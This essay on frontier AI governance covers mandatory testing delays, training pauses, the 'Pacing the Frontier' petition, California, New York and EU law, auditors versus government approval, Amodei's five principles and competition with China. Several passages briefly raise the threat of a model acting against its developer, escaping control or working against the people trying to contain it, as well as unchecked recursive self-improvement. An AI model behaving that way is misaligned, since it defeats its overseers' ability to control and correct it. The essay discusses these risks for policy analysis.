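Delay is attractive because a company can commit to it without first determining how dangerous a model is. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum delay. A company would file a hash of each new model version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the auditor could tell if the company later substituted a different version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because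 some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

Under this proposal, the company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang thinks that blocking further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing harm. annawang compares this proposal with a stricter one in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research.

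A fixed wait may not help, because the evidence may be no clearer on the last day than on the first. annawang's rule also applies only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so somebody would still have to measure capability, which was the original problem.

A pause in training goes furthest, because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that doesn't exist. The objection is that a company pausing alone would lose ground to others that might be less careful. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Individual companies can evidently pause briefly, though. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, and OpenAI disclosed on November 30 that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes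 the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

These options protect against different dangers. Restricted release removes much of the risk that criminals will use a model for hacking. It does little to prevent a model from acting against its developer, and for that danger the company has to decide before internal use or during training.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people inside the AI laboratories want governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown, rather than an immediate one, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing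 down alone.

The petition had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison later gave the figure as 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, senior staff at Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

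One early count, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that the signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are too small to show what most employees think, but an unusual number of the most senior researchers signed the petition. One Google DeepMind signer gave a reason that applies directly to release decisions. He wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

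Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the petition played down the danger. He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately. The comparison works well for a single company deciding whether to go ahead. It fits a whole country less well, because a country that stops may encourage others to build more dangerous AI, and closing a bridge carries no similar risk. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition's wording was soft but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

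### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

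*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Singer and colleagues think California will still need to improve its ability to evaluate models, and that the law should be only a first step.

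SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it judges risk and to follow its own framework, but not to get approval before a release. It sets no standard of proof, so the developer doesn't have to show that a model is even probably safe. If the framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" a danger, the law does little to clarify what counts as sufficient. The developer can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

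New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets the attorney general sue. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have set a standard for release, though a vague one. It was dropped during negotiations with the governor.

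The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As in California, a developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model.

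A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and to proceed only if a model stays within that limit. Of all these rules, this comes closest to a standard of proof, but each company writes its own criteria. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, and might have to if several companies set them at a level their saturated tests could no longer check.

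### Company, auditor or government

A company knows more about its model than anyone else and can act within hours. But its interests differ from the public's because it bears the full cost of a delay and only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose again that the harm would be 100 times the cost of delay, but that the company would bear only a tenth of that harm. The company would then break even on a release at a disaster probability of about 9%, compared with 1% for society. It would release a model even after an uninformative test.

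Legal liability can narrow this gap by making companies pay for more of the damage. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules, and doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and the worst disasters could cost far more.

Good intentions at most companies would not be enough either. Amodei argued that a single careless company could put the public at risk, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If each of five companies independently had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about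 41%.

Dean Ball would give outside auditors a larger role. He thinks models change too quickly for the government to write rules about each one, and that a safety standard could be obsolete within two or three months. He would regulate the laboratories instead. The government would certify private auditors, much as it certifies accountants, and they would check whether each laboratory followed its published framework and how it governed the use of AI to build better AI.

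An auditor of this kind can find a company ignoring its own rules, which matters more as those rules come to depend on judgment. But a company with weak rules could still pass by following them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a related criticism of the annual audits OpenAI proposed in June. Those audits would check whether a company had complied with its framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Staffing is another difficulty. Paul Roetzer, who runs the company SmarterX, guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers, and he doubts that many would leave a lab to audit one.

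A government could make the final decision, but the leading companies disagree about how much power it should have. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan notes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. She also points out that OpenAI didn't define "severe risk", which the evaluations depend on, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself.

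OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to replace state laws. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, companies could be free of California's rules, which are already in force, with no working substitute.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic suggested a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private tester would examine models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, and the system would include protections against political favouritism.

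Aviation regulators can rely on long experience of how aircraft fail and on tests that reproduce those failures. An AI regulator would have the same saturated tests as the companies, so the burden of proof would matter a lot. If the government had to show that a model was probably dangerous, a model with a 2.7% chance of being dangerous would always be released. If the company had to show that the chance was below 1%, it could seldom do so with a weak test, and the regulator would block most new models, including many safe ones. Giving the decision to a government removes the company's conflict of interest, but legislators would still have to choose one of these standards or set one in between.

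### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would cover training and internal use as well as release:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
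3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh reports that, for the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. He now prefers to have a qualified agency stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Unlike a limit on computing power, this rewards companies for better safeguards. But the agency would have to tell when a model has reached a threshold, which the companies themselves have found increasingly difficult. Parekh thinks the second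 and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. A programmer might use a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or might let the agent run experiments and choose the best results. A law would have to draw a line somewhere between these uses and a fully automated laboratory. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model helps build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. Amodei's waiting period would also need a line, because it would bar a new model only from work that makes later models more capable. annawang's version mostly avoids this problem by barring all internal use except safety testing.

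New rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. Khan describes required audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it was about to compete at the frontier. A high threshold for these requirements would exempt most start-ups, and public funding for tests would help the rest.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards prove effective. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Their plan could start sooner because it doesn't need Congress, but it would include no way to deal with a company that refused to join.

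A federal law is possible but far from certain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Licensing without rules

Ball objected mainly to how the government made its decisions in June. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the June order's voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He meant literally nobody, including the administration. A company with a model as capable as Mythos could not find out which safeguards would satisfy officials, because officials hadn't decided.

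Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, and the government had just limited the release of OpenAI's newest model. But he accepted that the catastrophic risks were real, and a month later he signed "Pacing the Frontier". People with no such stake made similar criticisms. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that Trump had taken control of releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examined export controls and sanctions and found that no single legal regime squarely supported the directive against Anthropic's models.

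The best defence of case-by-case decisions is that officials faced a new danger before anyone had written rules for it. That justifies a short emergency hold better than an ongoing system. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The defined administrative process Amodei requested would address much of Ball's objection if it included a published standard and a way to appeal.

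Ball also predicted that the government's approach would break the AI industry within three to six months. More than five months later, that hasn't happened, and Anthropic has completed a large share offering. But the holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were temporary, so the prediction wasn't fully tested.

### Competition with China

David Sacks objects to restrictions even if they follow clear rules. He argues that the United States is in a race with China, that Trump's strategy for winning was to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Restricting access reduces the revenue that pays for the next model and may send customers to Chinese competitors. Use of open Chinese models surged in June, though Axios attributed this to customers trying to cut costs.

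His argument is stronger against a pause in training than against restricted release. A model released only to selected partners is still available to the US government and American defenders, and is harder for Chinese companies to copy. A pause would delay the next model for everyone, including the military and security agencies.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American laboratories would also slow China. Chinese companies train models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they could steal American algorithms and models. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. If a three-month American pause reduced the speed of Chinese progress to 60% of normal, the United States would lose 1.8 months of its lead instead of three. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that percentage, and a pause could use up much of the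 lead if it is only a few months.

Amodei would try to protect the lead by other means. He wants strong controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin coordinating a slowdown.

The United States may have little lead left to protect in cybersecurity if the June evaluations were right that Chinese systems match the best American models.

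### Preparing for models that get out anyway

If capable models will spread regardless of what any one company or government decides, it makes sense to prepare for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and adapt to what AI does, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They regard alignment as only one of many defences.

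Resilience has the advantage of not depending on accurate tests. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none. Better encryption protects a bank even if an AI company misjudges its next model. Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities improve, which would leave some time to prepare. As evidence that AI has not yet automated AI research, they cite their own trial in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by the best agents.

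The same slowness is a problem for defenders such as hospitals and banks. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to update its systems. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake. A restricted release can provide some of that time, which helps only if defenders use it.

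In the opening example, resilience would reduce the harm from a dangerous model without changing the probability that it is dangerous. If preparation cut that harm from 100 times the harm from delay to 20 times, the break-even probability would rise from about 1% to almost 5%. A model with a 2.7% chance of being dangerous after passing the weaker test would then be acceptable. A reduction that large is plausible for hacking, where defenders can find and repair the same flaws attackers want to use. It is much less plausible for a model working against the people trying to contain it, since the model could look for whatever they hadn't prepared for.
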